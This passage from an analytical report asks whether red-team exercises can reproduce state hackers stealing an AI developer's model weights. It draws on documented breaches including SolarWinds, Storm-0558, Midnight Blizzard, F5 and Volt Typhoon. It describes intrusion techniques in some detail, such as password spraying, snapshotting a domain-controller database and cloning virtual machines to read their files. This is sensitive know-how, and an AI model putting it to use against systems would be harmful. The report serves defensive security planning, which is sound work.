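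The leak also gave everyone else the same tools. Within about a month of the release of the Windows exploits, a free kit popular with penetration testers included a version of EternalBlue. By then, the exploit worked only against clients that had failed to update. Private stockpiles can leak too. An executive at the exploit maker Trenchant sold some of the company's exploits to a Russian broker.

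### How the US government decides what to keep

FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) reported that the leaks drew attention to the US government's practice of stockpiling flaws. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw or report it to the software's maker. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. An intelligence agency may want to use a flaw that other departments want fixed because American companies run the same software.

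An agency submits a newly discovered flaw, and representatives of the interested agencies weigh its uses against the harm it could do. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions they consider, including how widely the software is used in important systems, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the government could get the same intelligence another way. The rediscovery rate matters because a flaw that others will soon find is more dangerous to keep.

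A charter published in November 2017 gives more detail, but it allows agreements with private suppliers and foreign partners to restrict disclosure. A contract with an exploit maker can therefore prevent the government from disclosing a flaw. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has said that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept.

### Whether commercial testers use zero-days

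Testers sometimes use zero-days. Some security firms sell subscriptions to a feed of undisclosed flaws, and Ablon and Bogart reported that subscribers use these in penetration tests. Testers also discover new flaws during tests. One company said its consultants found more zero-days than its research department, because clients had already installed complicated software that a researcher might need a month to set up. This evidence dates from 2017, and there seem to be no good public figures on how many tests now involve a zero-day. Ablon and Bogart thought many tests, and perhaps most, relied on known flaws.

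Buying an exploit for a single test rarely makes sense. A threat-led red-team test might cost £200,000 (very roughly $270,000). Tierney and colleagues' mid-range price for an exploit is about $1.26 million, almost five times as much. The testing firm would have to reuse the exploit with many clients, and each use could expose it.

If an exploit costs *C* and a defender has probability *p* of capturing it each time it is used, it lasts 1/*p* uses on average, so each use costs *p* × *C*. At a 5 percent risk, the $1.26 million exploit adds about $63,000 to the cost of each test. At 20 percent, it adds about $250,000, nearly doubling the price. These probabilities are illustrative, but the cost of a test depends heavily on keeping the exploit secret.

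It is hard to keep a software flaw secret after using it in a red-team test. A client with good security records which programs start on its machines, what they load into memory and which outside addresses they contact. Its monitoring software may also send a suspicious file to the vendor, which can then protect all its other customers. States risk exposure too, but they can test their tools against security products beforehand, as the NSA did, and save their best exploits for targets that justify the risk.

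The tester also has to explain afterwards how it got in. Naming the flaw will soon make the exploit worthless, but withholding it leaves the client unable to fix the hole it paid to learn about. Testers' duty to disclose comes mostly from contracts and professional custom. Ablon and Bogart found that testers who discover a zero-day at a client's site disclose it immediately. Disclosure sets *p* to 1 in the formula, so a single client bears the whole cost.

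The expense looks easier to justify for cheap exploits. A wealthy AI developer could pay a team to search for flaws in the gateways it uses, report them to the gateways' makers and use them in a test before the fixes arrive. The test would at least show whether the defenders notice an unfamiliar exploit, but searching for flaws would take time the team could have spent attacking the rest of the network.

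### Starting inside the network instead

An assumed-breach test avoids these costs by giving the testers a foothold. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and they recommended that defenders assume they have already been compromised. If they are right, a developer learns little from paying testers to prove that one more zero-day exists, and the testers' time is better spent on the route from the foothold to the model weights.

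But an intruder who wants to steal weights unnoticed must first get in unnoticed and then reach the weights from there. An assumed-breach test starts the testers inside, so it measures only the second step. If the testers have a 50 percent chance of reaching the weights undetected, a real attacker's overall chance could be close to 50 percent when nobody monitors the gateway, or close to zero when the defenders would spot the break-in within minutes. The test result is therefore an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success.

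It is a ceiling only if the testers' foothold and tools are as good as the attacker's. Employee laptops usually run monitoring software, but most of the gateways that state groups prefer don't. A compromised gateway may also let the intruder collect passwords as staff log in. Testers who start on a laptop could therefore be caught doing something that a state would do undetected from a gateway.

A state may also have more zero-days to use once it is inside. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four in Microsoft software. If an isolation barrier protects the weights and the testers have no exploit for it, they will report that it held, even though a state with the right zero-day might get through.

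Skipping the break-in can also make the defences look worse than they are. Exploits sometimes crash the program they attack or fail on an unexpected configuration, and an alert defender may investigate the crash. Testers who log in with a borrowed password don't cause such crashes, so defenders lose that chance to detect them.

A developer can fix some of this cheaply. It can start the testers with access to a gateway, then help them past each internal barrier that a state might break. To find out whether anyone would notice the initial break-in, it can leave a recent fix off a spare gateway, isolate that machine from anything valuable and let the testers exploit the known flaw. This is easier to detect than a real zero-day because monitoring software may already recognise the exploit, so defenders who miss it would probably miss a zero-day too.

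### Who the best exploit makers work for

Some private exploit makers are as good as states. Ablon and Bogart judged that the skills and methods of BUSBY's researchers rivalled those of state teams. One expert they consulted suggested that about 1,500 researchers worldwide work at the top level, while another thought that 3,000 worked for US defence contractors alone. Many members of Project Zero, a Google team that finds flaws so that they can be fixed, had worked for governments or for firms that sold exploits to governments.

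The exploits themselves are harder to obtain. Two of the groups that Ablon and Bogart interviewed had only three or four customers each. Buyers generally demand exclusivity, and some makers lease an exploit for about two years at a time. A maker with an exclusive contract cannot use the same exploit to test an AI developer's security.

Exploit sales don't always bring in much money, despite the prices brokers advertise. A firm with seven or eight top researchers might earn $1 million to $2.5 million a year from exploits and spend most of it on their pay. One group earned only 6 or 7 percent of its revenue from exploits and most of the rest from consulting and selling tools. An AI developer may therefore be able to hire people who also write exploits for a government. They couldn't use the exploits they had already sold and would have to look for new ones while working for the developer.

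## How states broke into well-defended technology companies

Investigations of real break-ins show which of a state's advantages its hackers used. Six intrusions between 2009 and 2025 have unusually detailed public records. The victims were Google, the security firm RSA, the software maker SolarWinds and its customers, Microsoft (twice) and F5, which makes equipment for managing network traffic. Like leading AI developers, these companies had money, skilled security staff and secrets that foreign governments wanted.

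### Google and RSA: zero-days aimed at employees

In mid-December 2009, Google found intruders in its corporate network. A month later, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) traced the attack to China and disclosed that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. Google believed that one of their main goals was to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. They apparently got into only two accounts and saw only details such as subject lines. They also targeted at least 20 other large companies, in a campaign now known as Operation Aurora.

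Two days after the announcement, Microsoft confirmed that the attackers had exploited a flaw in its Internet Explorer browser that it had not yet fixed. An employee who opened a malicious web page could give them control of the computer without noticing.

Google did not give the date of the break-in or explain how its staff discovered it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major breaches, interviewed Google and later gave more detail about the intruders' interests in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group behind Aurora tried to learn where companies kept the source code of their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how the companies managed the keys behind login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. An intruder with those keys can enter accounts without a password.

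Tens of millions of people used RSA's SecurID tokens, small devices that display a constantly changing login code. A week before RSA was breached in March 2011, visitors from a large financial company told staff at RSA's security operations centre that they wanted one too, according to Cybereason's *RSA Breach*, a podcast featuring two former executives ten years later.

The intruders sent emails titled "2011 Recruitment Plan" to two small groups of RSA employees over two days, according to Route Fifty's *RSA hack exploited Flash vulnerability* (2011). None of the recipients was an obvious target. There were four, according to eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*, and the mail system put the message in the junk folder. One employee opened the email and its attached spreadsheet anyway.

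The spreadsheet contained an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash, a program for playing animations and video. The exploit installed Poison Ivy, a remote-control program that anyone could download. According to *Details of the RSA Hack* (Schneier, 2011), the security firm F-Secure considered the exploit advanced, but not the email or Poison Ivy. From the employee's computer, the intruders reached the SecurID files and sent them to a machine at an outside hosting company.

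RSA told customers that its security systems had identified the attack in progress. The podcast credits an attentive employee who noticed sensitive data leaving. RSA had a tool that should have blocked outgoing encrypted files, but the intruders had tampered with it.

Sam Curry, RSA's former chief technology officer, gave Cybereason details that RSA had not published in 2011. He said the intruders first hacked a human-resources partner and used its correspondence with RSA to get in. RSA's staff watched them for a while before trying to expel them, and found two groups from the same country. One group had about eight people, who kept office hours, took regular lunch breaks and "weren't very talented". The other was much more professional and had hacked the first group. Curry had a reputation to defend, and outsiders can't check most of this. But the weaker group he described resembles i-Soon,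 the struggling Chinese contractor.

Accounts also differ on how much the theft mattered. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that the intruders stole the secret keys used to generate SecurID codes. Curry said RSA concluded in October 2011 that the intruders had probably not obtained the key needed to read the stolen data, which made the breach "probably a non-event". That is hard to reconcile with RSA's earlier statement. According to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), RSA confirmed in a June 2011 letter that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

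### SolarWinds: a backdoor in a signed update

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye disclosed that hackers had broken into its network and stolen its red-team tools. Few companies knew more about state hackers, since FireEye did a large part of its business investigating their break-ins.

FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the company noticed the intrusion when a member of its security staff saw that an employee had two phones registered for logging in. The staff member called the employee, who had registered only one of them.

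Investigators traced the break-in to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. FireEye revealed in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that someone had hidden a backdoor, a concealed way in, inside Orion's updates. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin explained in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (2020) that the backdoor was part of a component carrying SolarWinds' digital signature, which computers check to confirm that software comes from its maker. The backdoor lay dormant for a while after installation, then contacted the attackers' servers. It also checked the machine for antivirus and forensic tools.

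According to Cybersecurity Help's *FireEye reveals global SolarWinds supply chain attack* (2020), the attackers' altered updates carried digital signatures dated March to May 2020, and customers downloaded them from SolarWinds' website. Some customers could therefore have had the backdoor for about nine months. Customers who installed updates promptly received the backdoor sooner.

The intruders did not need a zero-day to enter FireEye or any other customer this way. It is less clear how they got into SolarWinds. The company considered a guessed password, a deceptive email and a zero-day in another firm's product, but did not settle on an explanation.

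The backdoor gave the intruders far more victims than they could handle. FireEye found that attacking each victim required "meticulous planning and manual interaction", Janes reported. Microsoft was one of the victims, and The Stack reported that the intruders downloaded source code from the part of its cloud service that controls who can log in.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and lets the user in. Anyone with the key can forge a token in another person's name.

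By May 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had a Microsoft signing key. The group used it to forge login tokens and enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

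Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. However, it replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the procedure led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

An old consumer key should not have worked on government email, but Storm-0558 also exploited a zero-day flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens. The flaw made the service accept consumer keys for business and government accounts. With the key and the flaw, the group could open almost any mailbox on the service. Customers could not have patched the flaw because Microsoft ran the system itself.

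The State Department discovered the intrusion. It paid Microsoft for a more expensive licence that included detailed records of mailbox access, and its security staff had used those records to write an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi". On 16 June 2023 the alert went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have looked normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Few, if any, of the other victims had paid for the extra records.

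Microsoft never found out how the key was stolen. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 the company announced that the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program crashes. It then realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the announcement.

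Microsoft suspected a link to an earlier break-in. Storm-0558 had hacked the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing the compromise, and in 2021 the group used the computer to enter Microsoft's network. There is no direct evidence that the group took the key then. If so, it may have kept the key for two years before using it against these mailboxes.

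The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". This conclusion doesn't rest on hindsight alone, because the board compared Microsoft with other large cloud providers and found that the others already had controls that could have blocked or detected the forged tokens.

### Microsoft's old test account

Five months after Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, a Russian group broke into the company by guessing a password. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US and British governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. FireEye's investigators blamed the same group for the SolarWinds campaign.

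Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how Midnight Blizzard used password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account locks after too many failures. Midnight Blizzard targeted few accounts and made few attempts on each. It also sent its traffic through household internet addresses, which made the attempts hard to detect. It guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, a second check such as a code on a phone.

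The intruders used a test account to reach an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications, set up a user account to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones permission to read employees' mailboxes.

Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the break-in about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024, in its records of mailbox access. By then the group had read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group was initially looking for what the company knew about it. The company said that the break-in did not involve a flaw in its products.

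Microsoft first announced that it had no evidence the intruders had reached source code. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that they had used information from the stolen emails, which included passwords and other login secrets, to get into some source-code repositories and internal systems. They were still trying to get further, and had increased some of their password guessing as much as tenfold in February. *Mitigating the Significant Risk From Nation-State Compromise of Microsoft Corporate Email System* (2024), a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, added that the stolen emails included correspondence with federal agencies.

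The Aurora group and Midnight Blizzard both stole valuable material from some of the world's richest technology companies, but the tools they needed were very different. The Aurora group had to have a reliable exploit for an unfixed flaw in a major browser, while one weak password on an account that Microsoft had neglected was enough for Midnight Blizzard.

The SolarWinds campaign had shown that Midnight Blizzard could do much more than guess passwords. But guessing a password takes little effort and doesn't risk exposing a valuable exploit, so a simple break-in is poor evidence that the attacker was weak. A company can't assume that its most capable enemies will use their most advanced methods, or that defending against those methods will keep it safe from them.

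### F5's neglected gateway

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and filter traffic between the internet and a company's systems. F5's customers include 85 percent of the Fortune 500, so knowing about flaws in BIG-IP would help a state break into many other companies.

F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that state hackers had been in its network. It disclosed the breach in mid-October, after the Department of Justice had asked it to wait, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). The intruders had stolen some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws F5 was still fixing.

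F5 has not published an account of how the intruders got in. Claims Journal (2025), citing unnamed people whom F5 had briefed, reported that they entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. F5 told customers that its staff had not followed the security guidelines it gives customers. This suggests that the intruders did not need a zero-day, although the article doesn't identify the flaw.

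The intruders then moved to the virtual machines F5 used to run other systems and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the people briefed said that attackers do this to wait until a company deletes its logs, the records investigators use to reconstruct a break-in. Many companies delete logs after about a year because storing them is expensive. The intruders stayed for roughly 20 months. People familiar with the matter blamed Chinese state hackers, an accusation a Chinese official called groundless.

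The theft also shows that states can acquire zero-days by stealing a vendor's records of unfixed flaws, as well as by finding or buying them. In October, F5 released fixes for the serious flaws described in the stolen files, so for at least two months the intruders knew about flaws that customers could not fix. F5 saw no sign that anyone had exploited them, and knew of no undisclosed flaws in the most dangerous class.

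In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief conceded that the company's controls had been "uneven". F5 has since improved its automated tracking and patching of equipment and installed monitoring software on its own BIG-IP gateways.

### What hired testers could have found

The companies and the review board mostly discussed what the victims should have done, so what hired testers could have found has to be inferred from how the intruders got in.

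Ordinary testers would have had the best chance of breaking in at F5 and through Microsoft's test account. A penetration test of internet-facing systems usually starts with a scan for outdated or exposed software, which would probably have found F5's vulnerable gateway. Commercial red teams also routinely guess passwords and look for applications with too much access. Judging by the public accounts, a good private firm had the capabilities needed for both break-ins.

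Scope would have been the bigger obstacle for a red team, since a client is unlikely to list a machine or account it has forgotten. F5's decision to improve its inventory suggests it may not have had a full list of its equipment. A test plan for Microsoft would probably have included the main corporate login and left out an old test environment. A red team free to choose its own route would have had a better chance of finding either weakness, but it might have got in another way and never looked for them.

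Companies can find some of these weaknesses without a simulated attack. Microsoft now advises customers to list every application that can read their mail and remove access that the applications no longer need. A consultant with administrator access could do this much faster than a red team could find the same problem from outside.

A 12-week test also could not have reproduced the intruder's long period of inactivity at F5. The client could test for the same problem by staging a small intrusion, waiting 14 months and asking its defenders to reconstruct what happened. If they have already deleted the logs, a real intruder who waited that long could also leave them unable to reconstruct the intrusion.

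At Google and RSA, testers without a zero-day could not have broken in the way the attackers did. They could instead have started with access to an employee's laptop and tried to reach the source code or the SecurID files. If Curry was right about the weaker group at RSA, the rest of the intrusion did not require exceptional skill. Testers might also have found that they could tamper with the tool meant to block outgoing encrypted files. They could have emailed employees a harmless attachment to see who opened it, though this would not have shown whether RSA could detect an unfamiliar exploit. They would not have been allowed to attack the partner Curry described unless it had agreed to take part.

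A red team working for FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, had no right to break into SolarWinds and alter its Orion software. It could have asked FireEye for control of the Orion server and then tried to reach FireEye's red-team tools from there. This would have realistically imitated the later stages of the attack, but someone would have had to choose Orion from the many programs FireEye trusted.

SolarWinds could have hired testers to target the system that builds and signs its updates. The testers might have shown that a harmless change could reach customers with a valid signature. SolarWinds did not identify how the intruders got in, so it is impossible to judge whether the testers would have used the same route.

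The stolen signing key was the hardest case for outsiders to test. A test ordered by the State Department would not have covered Microsoft's identity system, because customers cannot authorise attacks on their cloud provider's internal systems. Even CISA, which investigated the breach, could not reproduce the forged token because it did not have the key. It could imitate only what the intruders did after they logged in.

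Microsoft could have arranged a much better test. A reviewer with a list of active keys would have noticed that one was several years old. Testers with a consumer key in a test environment could have tried it on business mailboxes, and Microsoft speculated that Storm-0558 might have discovered the flaw by trial and error. Such a test would have required a client willing to hand over a powerful key, or a copy of the system with a less dangerous one. It still might not have revealed how Storm-0558 obtained the real key.

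### What six cases can support

The table sums up the cases. Its last column is inference, and "ordinary test" means a commercial test without a zero-day.

| Victim | Way in | Zero-day needed? | Time inside | What the intruders took | Who noticed | Could an ordinary test have found the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Malicious web page | Yes, in a browser | Not published | Intellectual property | Google | Only weaknesses after entry |
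| RSA, 2011 | Email attachment | Yes, in Flash | Not published | SecurID data | RSA | Only weaknesses after entry |
| SolarWinds' customers, 2020 | Signed software update | No; unknown for SolarWinds itself | Up to about nine months | FireEye's red-team tools, some Microsoft source code | FireEye | Not the altered update; later steps if testers started on the Orion server |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Forged login tokens | Yes, in Microsoft's own service | At least six weeks | Government email | State Department | Yes for the old key and the flaw, with Microsoft's help; unknown for the theft |
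| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Guessed password | No | About seven weeks before detection | Executives' email, later source code | Microsoft | Yes, if the scope included old test accounts |
| F5, 2023–25 | Exposed F5 software | Apparently not | About 20 months | Source code, details of unfixed flaws | Not published | Yes, if the scope included the machine |

Large security budgets did not keep states out of these companies. Microsoft and F5 had strong security in many places, but not everywhere. The review board found Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and F5 admitted that its controls were uneven. The intruders needed only one weak point, and an AI developer with a large security team could have one without knowing it.

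The methods varied too much for any single kind of test to cover them. A developer that tested only for zero-days would have missed the guessed password, and one that tested only its own network would have missed the altered update.

The table does not show how often states need zero-days. Three of the six cases clearly involved one, but the table covers only famous, well-documented breaches and omits failed attacks and intrusions that nobody discovered or disclosed. The cases are also not independent. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports evidence linking Storm-0558 to both Aurora and the RSA breach, and Midnight Blizzard was behind both the SolarWinds campaign and the password guessing at Microsoft. The six breaches may therefore largely reflect the habits of three or four groups.

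## How often state hackers use ordinary methods, and what the records miss

Six famous breaches cannot show how states usually work. Rob Joyce had a much wider view as head of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking division, from April 2013. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a public talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference, Joyce (2016) argued that state hackers mostly get in through patience and don't often need zero-days.

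### Joyce's case for patience

Joyce divided an intrusion into six stages, according to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016). The hackers study the target, break in, secure lasting access, install their tools, move through the network and collect what they came for. In the first stage, Joyce said, NSA teams study a network until they know it better than its designers, who know which technologies they meant to use but may not know which ones are actually running. Those can include neglected equipment such as F5's gateway.

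A small or brief mistake can be enough to let state hackers in. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, a copy of Wired's report on the talk, gives some of his examples. If 97 items pass a penetration test and three obscure ones fail, state hackers will attack those three. If a company opens its network for a weekend so that a supplier's engineer can repair a device remotely, they may be waiting for that weekend. Once inside, they look for administrators' passwords, which are sometimes stored in scripts or sent over the network unencrypted.

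Joyce said that in any large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days, and that other routes were easier and less risky. He did not deny that the NSA used zero-days. He also described NSA penetration testers who returned to a network after two years and found that nobody had fixed the faults they had reported the first time.

There are reasons to be cautious about Joyce's account. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, asked why the NSA had put him on stage. The agency was trying to win back trust after the Snowden leaks, and Joyce left out its more exotic techniques, such as Quantum Insert. He also said that the NSA held very few zero-days. Seven months later the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's exploits, although the leak doesn't show how many it held at the time of the talk. But Joyce's advice would have made his own unit's work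 harder. It included installing updates promptly and recording network traffic on a separate device, with an administrator who reads the records.

His claim was also about large networks, which tend to contain a forgotten machine or a careless employee. An AI developer could keep its model weights on a small, isolated system with few users and few programs. A patient attacker would find fewer mistakes there and would be more likely to need a zero-day for the last step.

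### What investigators have recorded since

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes yearly statistics on the break-ins it investigates for clients. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of this work from 2025. Exploits were the most common way in, at 32 percent of intrusions. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee or a help desk into granting access, accounted for 11 percent, and email phishing for 6 percent. In another 10 percent, the intruders used access that an earlier break-in had created. Stolen credentials accounted for 9 percent, according to SecurityWeek.

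The figure for exploits includes attacks on known flaws that the victim had not fixed, which Joyce counted among the ordinary methods. Kutscher also estimated that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its fix comes out. But that average counts each flaw once, and most of the break-ins through a flaw may still happen after the fix. So neither number gives the share of intrusions that began with a zero-day. Both numbers cover attacks by criminals as well as states.

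Espionage intrusions do differ in dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside before anyone discovers it. The median was 14 days for all intrusions, but 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The overall median had been 11 days the year before, and Mandiant attributed most of the rise to these two groups. The minimum 12-week attack phase of a European bank test is more than five weeks shorter than the median dwell time for espionage.

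Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate state activity over a longer period. Their paper, *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, analysed 1,509 technical reports from 2014 to 2023. "Advanced persistent threat" is the security industry's term for a patient, well-resourced intruder, usually one working for a state. The attackers got in mainly through malicious documents and emails tailored to their recipients. Campaigns lasted 137 days on average, ranging from one day to nearly five years.

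The same researchers found that zero-day use peaked between 2014 and 2016 and then declined, which supports Joyce. Google's count of exploited zero-days was highest in 2023, but the two results are compatible because Google counts flaws used by any kind of attacker, while the researchers looked at reports on particular campaigns. The number of reports they collected fell from 207 for 2020 to 74 for 2023, so the last few years of their data are weaker evidence of a trend.

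### Volt Typhoon and living off the land

Intruders who are "living off the land" use programs already on the victim's computers instead of installing malware that security software could detect. Windows comes with commands for listing users, checking network connections, copying files and running scripts on other machines. Administrators use these commands every day, so a company can't just block them. Its defenders have to work out whether a command came from an administrator or from someone using the administrator's password.

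The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. It broke into American communications, energy, transport and water companies, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), published with the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies. Investigators saw indications that the group had kept its access to some of the companies' networks for at least five years.

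Volt Typhoon usually got in through a router, firewall or remote-access gateway. It often used publicly available exploits for known flaws, though it could also find zero-days of its own. In one case it probably exploited an unpatched firewall, and on the same device it found the password of an administrator with control over the whole network.

The intruders generally targeted the domain controller next. This server checks passwords on a Windows network and keeps a database of every account, with the passwords in scrambled form. Windows locks the database file while the server is running, so the intruders used an ordinary Windows command to take a snapshot of the disk and copied the file from the snapshot. They then moved the copy to their own computers and worked out the passwords there, out of the victim's sight.

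From then on they could log in as employees. They did very little inside most networks except look around and steal the database again to keep their passwords current. At one victim they probably took it from three domain controllers over four years. In some networks they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would look odd. They also looked through folders of vulnerability-testing material at one organisation. A red team's report is valuable to an intruder too, particularly if the client is slow to fix the faults it describes.

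A competent private tester could use nearly all of Volt Typhoon's techniques. The group even used Mimikatz, a free password-stealing program that red teams routinely use. Its advantages were preparation, discipline and the ability to wait.

The case is an imperfect guide to the theft of model weights for two reasons. Some of the victims were small organisations with limited security, unlike a leading AI developer. CISA also judged that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future conflict, so it mostly did not need to extract large amounts of data. Stealing model weights requires moving very large files, which gives defenders another chance to notice.

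### BRICKSTORM

A second Chinese campaign is closer to what an AI developer might face. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, described intrusions at American technology companies, law firms and suppliers of online software. They attributed the campaign to a group of suspected Chinese hackers and named it after the backdoor the intruders installed. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. (This is a mean, which a few very long stays can pull up, so it should not be set directly against the median of 122.)

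The intruders put BRICKSTORM on network appliances that cannot run normal monitoring software. From there they often moved to vCenter, a program that controls a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that share hardware). In at least two cases they used vCenter to copy an important server, such as a domain controller or a password vault. They never switched the copy on, so they could read its files without starting its security software. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruders created a copy and deleted it within half an hour.

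Some of what they took would interest anyone who wanted to steal from an AI developer. They read the email of software developers and system administrators, and they used valid passwords to download whole repositories of internal source code. After one victim began investigating, the group responded by installing a new copy of the backdoor with a timer that kept it inactive until a date months away.

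Mandiant often could not tell how the intruders had got in, because the victims had already deleted the relevant logs. In at least one case, the intruders used a zero-day. The M-Trends percentages for entry methods cover only intrusions where investigators identified the method, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* noted. These are the best-known figures on how attackers get in, and they probably underrepresent the most patient spies, who stay hidden until the logs are gone.

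BRICKSTORM and Volt Typhoon support what Joyce said about patience. His remarks about zero-days are less accurate now, at least for the gateways and firewalls at the edge of a network. In 2024, shortly after retiring from the NSA, he described recent attacks on these devices at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. Duo's *Zero Day Piled on Zero Day* took its title from his description.

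### Intrusions that nobody caught

All of these records except Joyce's testimony contain only intrusions that somebody caught. If zero-days and custom tools make an intruder harder to catch, these methods will look rarer in the records than they are.

Median dwell times also leave out intrusions that nobody has detected yet, because investigators can calculate how long an intruder stayed only after finding the intrusion. If Volt Typhoon had gone unnoticed for another five years, its intrusions would have been missing from dwell-time statistics published during those years.

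More data of the same kind does not solve this. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) examined how often public sources carried signs of an attack before it happened. It could include only attacks that had left at least one such sign, so it cannot measure how many attacks leave none.

Some of the intrusions missing from the records may have used ordinary methods. Ordinary tools, used carefully, can hide an intruder as well as a secret exploit can. Volt Typhoon, for example, stayed hidden for years using commands built into Windows.

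Using ordinary methods can also hide who the intruder was. Investigators often link an attack to a group by the group's distinctive habits, and an intruder who types the same commands as any administrator shows few of them. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), which looked for behaviours that only one known group displays, warned that the more behaviours analysts need to identify a group, the more likely an attack is to go unattributed. Some state intrusions that used ordinary methods may therefore be recorded as the work of unknown attackers or criminals.

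Joyce's testimony is valuable here because he knew about NSA operations that no victim ever discovered, and he still said that zero-days were uncommon. Outsiders cannot check his claim, and it describes one agency about ten years ago. But it is some evidence that undetected state hacking resembles detected state hacking more than the objection implies.

### What companies and intelligence services can see

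Security companies learn about state hackers mainly from the victims' side. Their software monitors clients' machines for suspicious activity. They collect malware samples, many of which the public uploads to shared scanning services. Their investigators also examine the computers of companies that have discovered a break-in. A security company with a hundred thousand client networks can spot a tool that turns up in several of them, but it is much less likely to see an attack on a non-client.

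Signals intelligence agencies can watch from the attackers' side by intercepting the traffic between hackers and the machines they control, or by breaking into the hackers' own computers. The agencies may then see failed operations, targets the hackers have not yet attacked and tools they have not yet used.

One public example involves Cozy Bear, another name for the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. In January 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had entered the group's network in the summer of 2014. The Russians were working in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. The Dutch also took control of a security camera there, which let them photograph the people coming in and compare their faces with those of known Russian spies.

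That November, according to the same reports, the Dutch watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans. The warning helped the defenders counter the intruders' moves as they happened, and the defenders expelled them after about a day. The Dutch had access to the group for between one and two and a half years. The journalists relied on unnamed American and Dutch sources, and the Dutch government did not confirm the details.

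The Dutch service photographed the attackers and saw an operation start, which no investigator could have done from a victim's logs. But it watched only one group, for a limited time. FireEye, a private company, uncovered the same group's later SolarWinds campaign, even though US government agencies were among the victims. According to Duo, Joyce and his successor at the NSA, David Luber, told the RSA Conference that the agency needs to combine what it sees with what companies see.

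The two views are hard to combine in public. An agency that publishes what it saw inside a hacker's network may reveal its presence, and the hackers will then shut it out. At USENIX Enigma, Joyce said that the government could not disclose everything it knew about who was behind an attack, because the same attackers would be back. Joint warnings like the one on Volt Typhoon pass some government knowledge to private defenders and testers, but they come out late. US agencies first publicised Volt Typhoon's activity in May 2023, years after the group had entered some of its victims' networks.

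### How little paid threat intelligence overlaps

Companies can buy more detailed threat intelligence than vendors publish, with high-end subscriptions costing roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. But each vendor seems to see only a small part of what attackers do. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) could test this in *A different cup of TI?* because one of them interned at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors.

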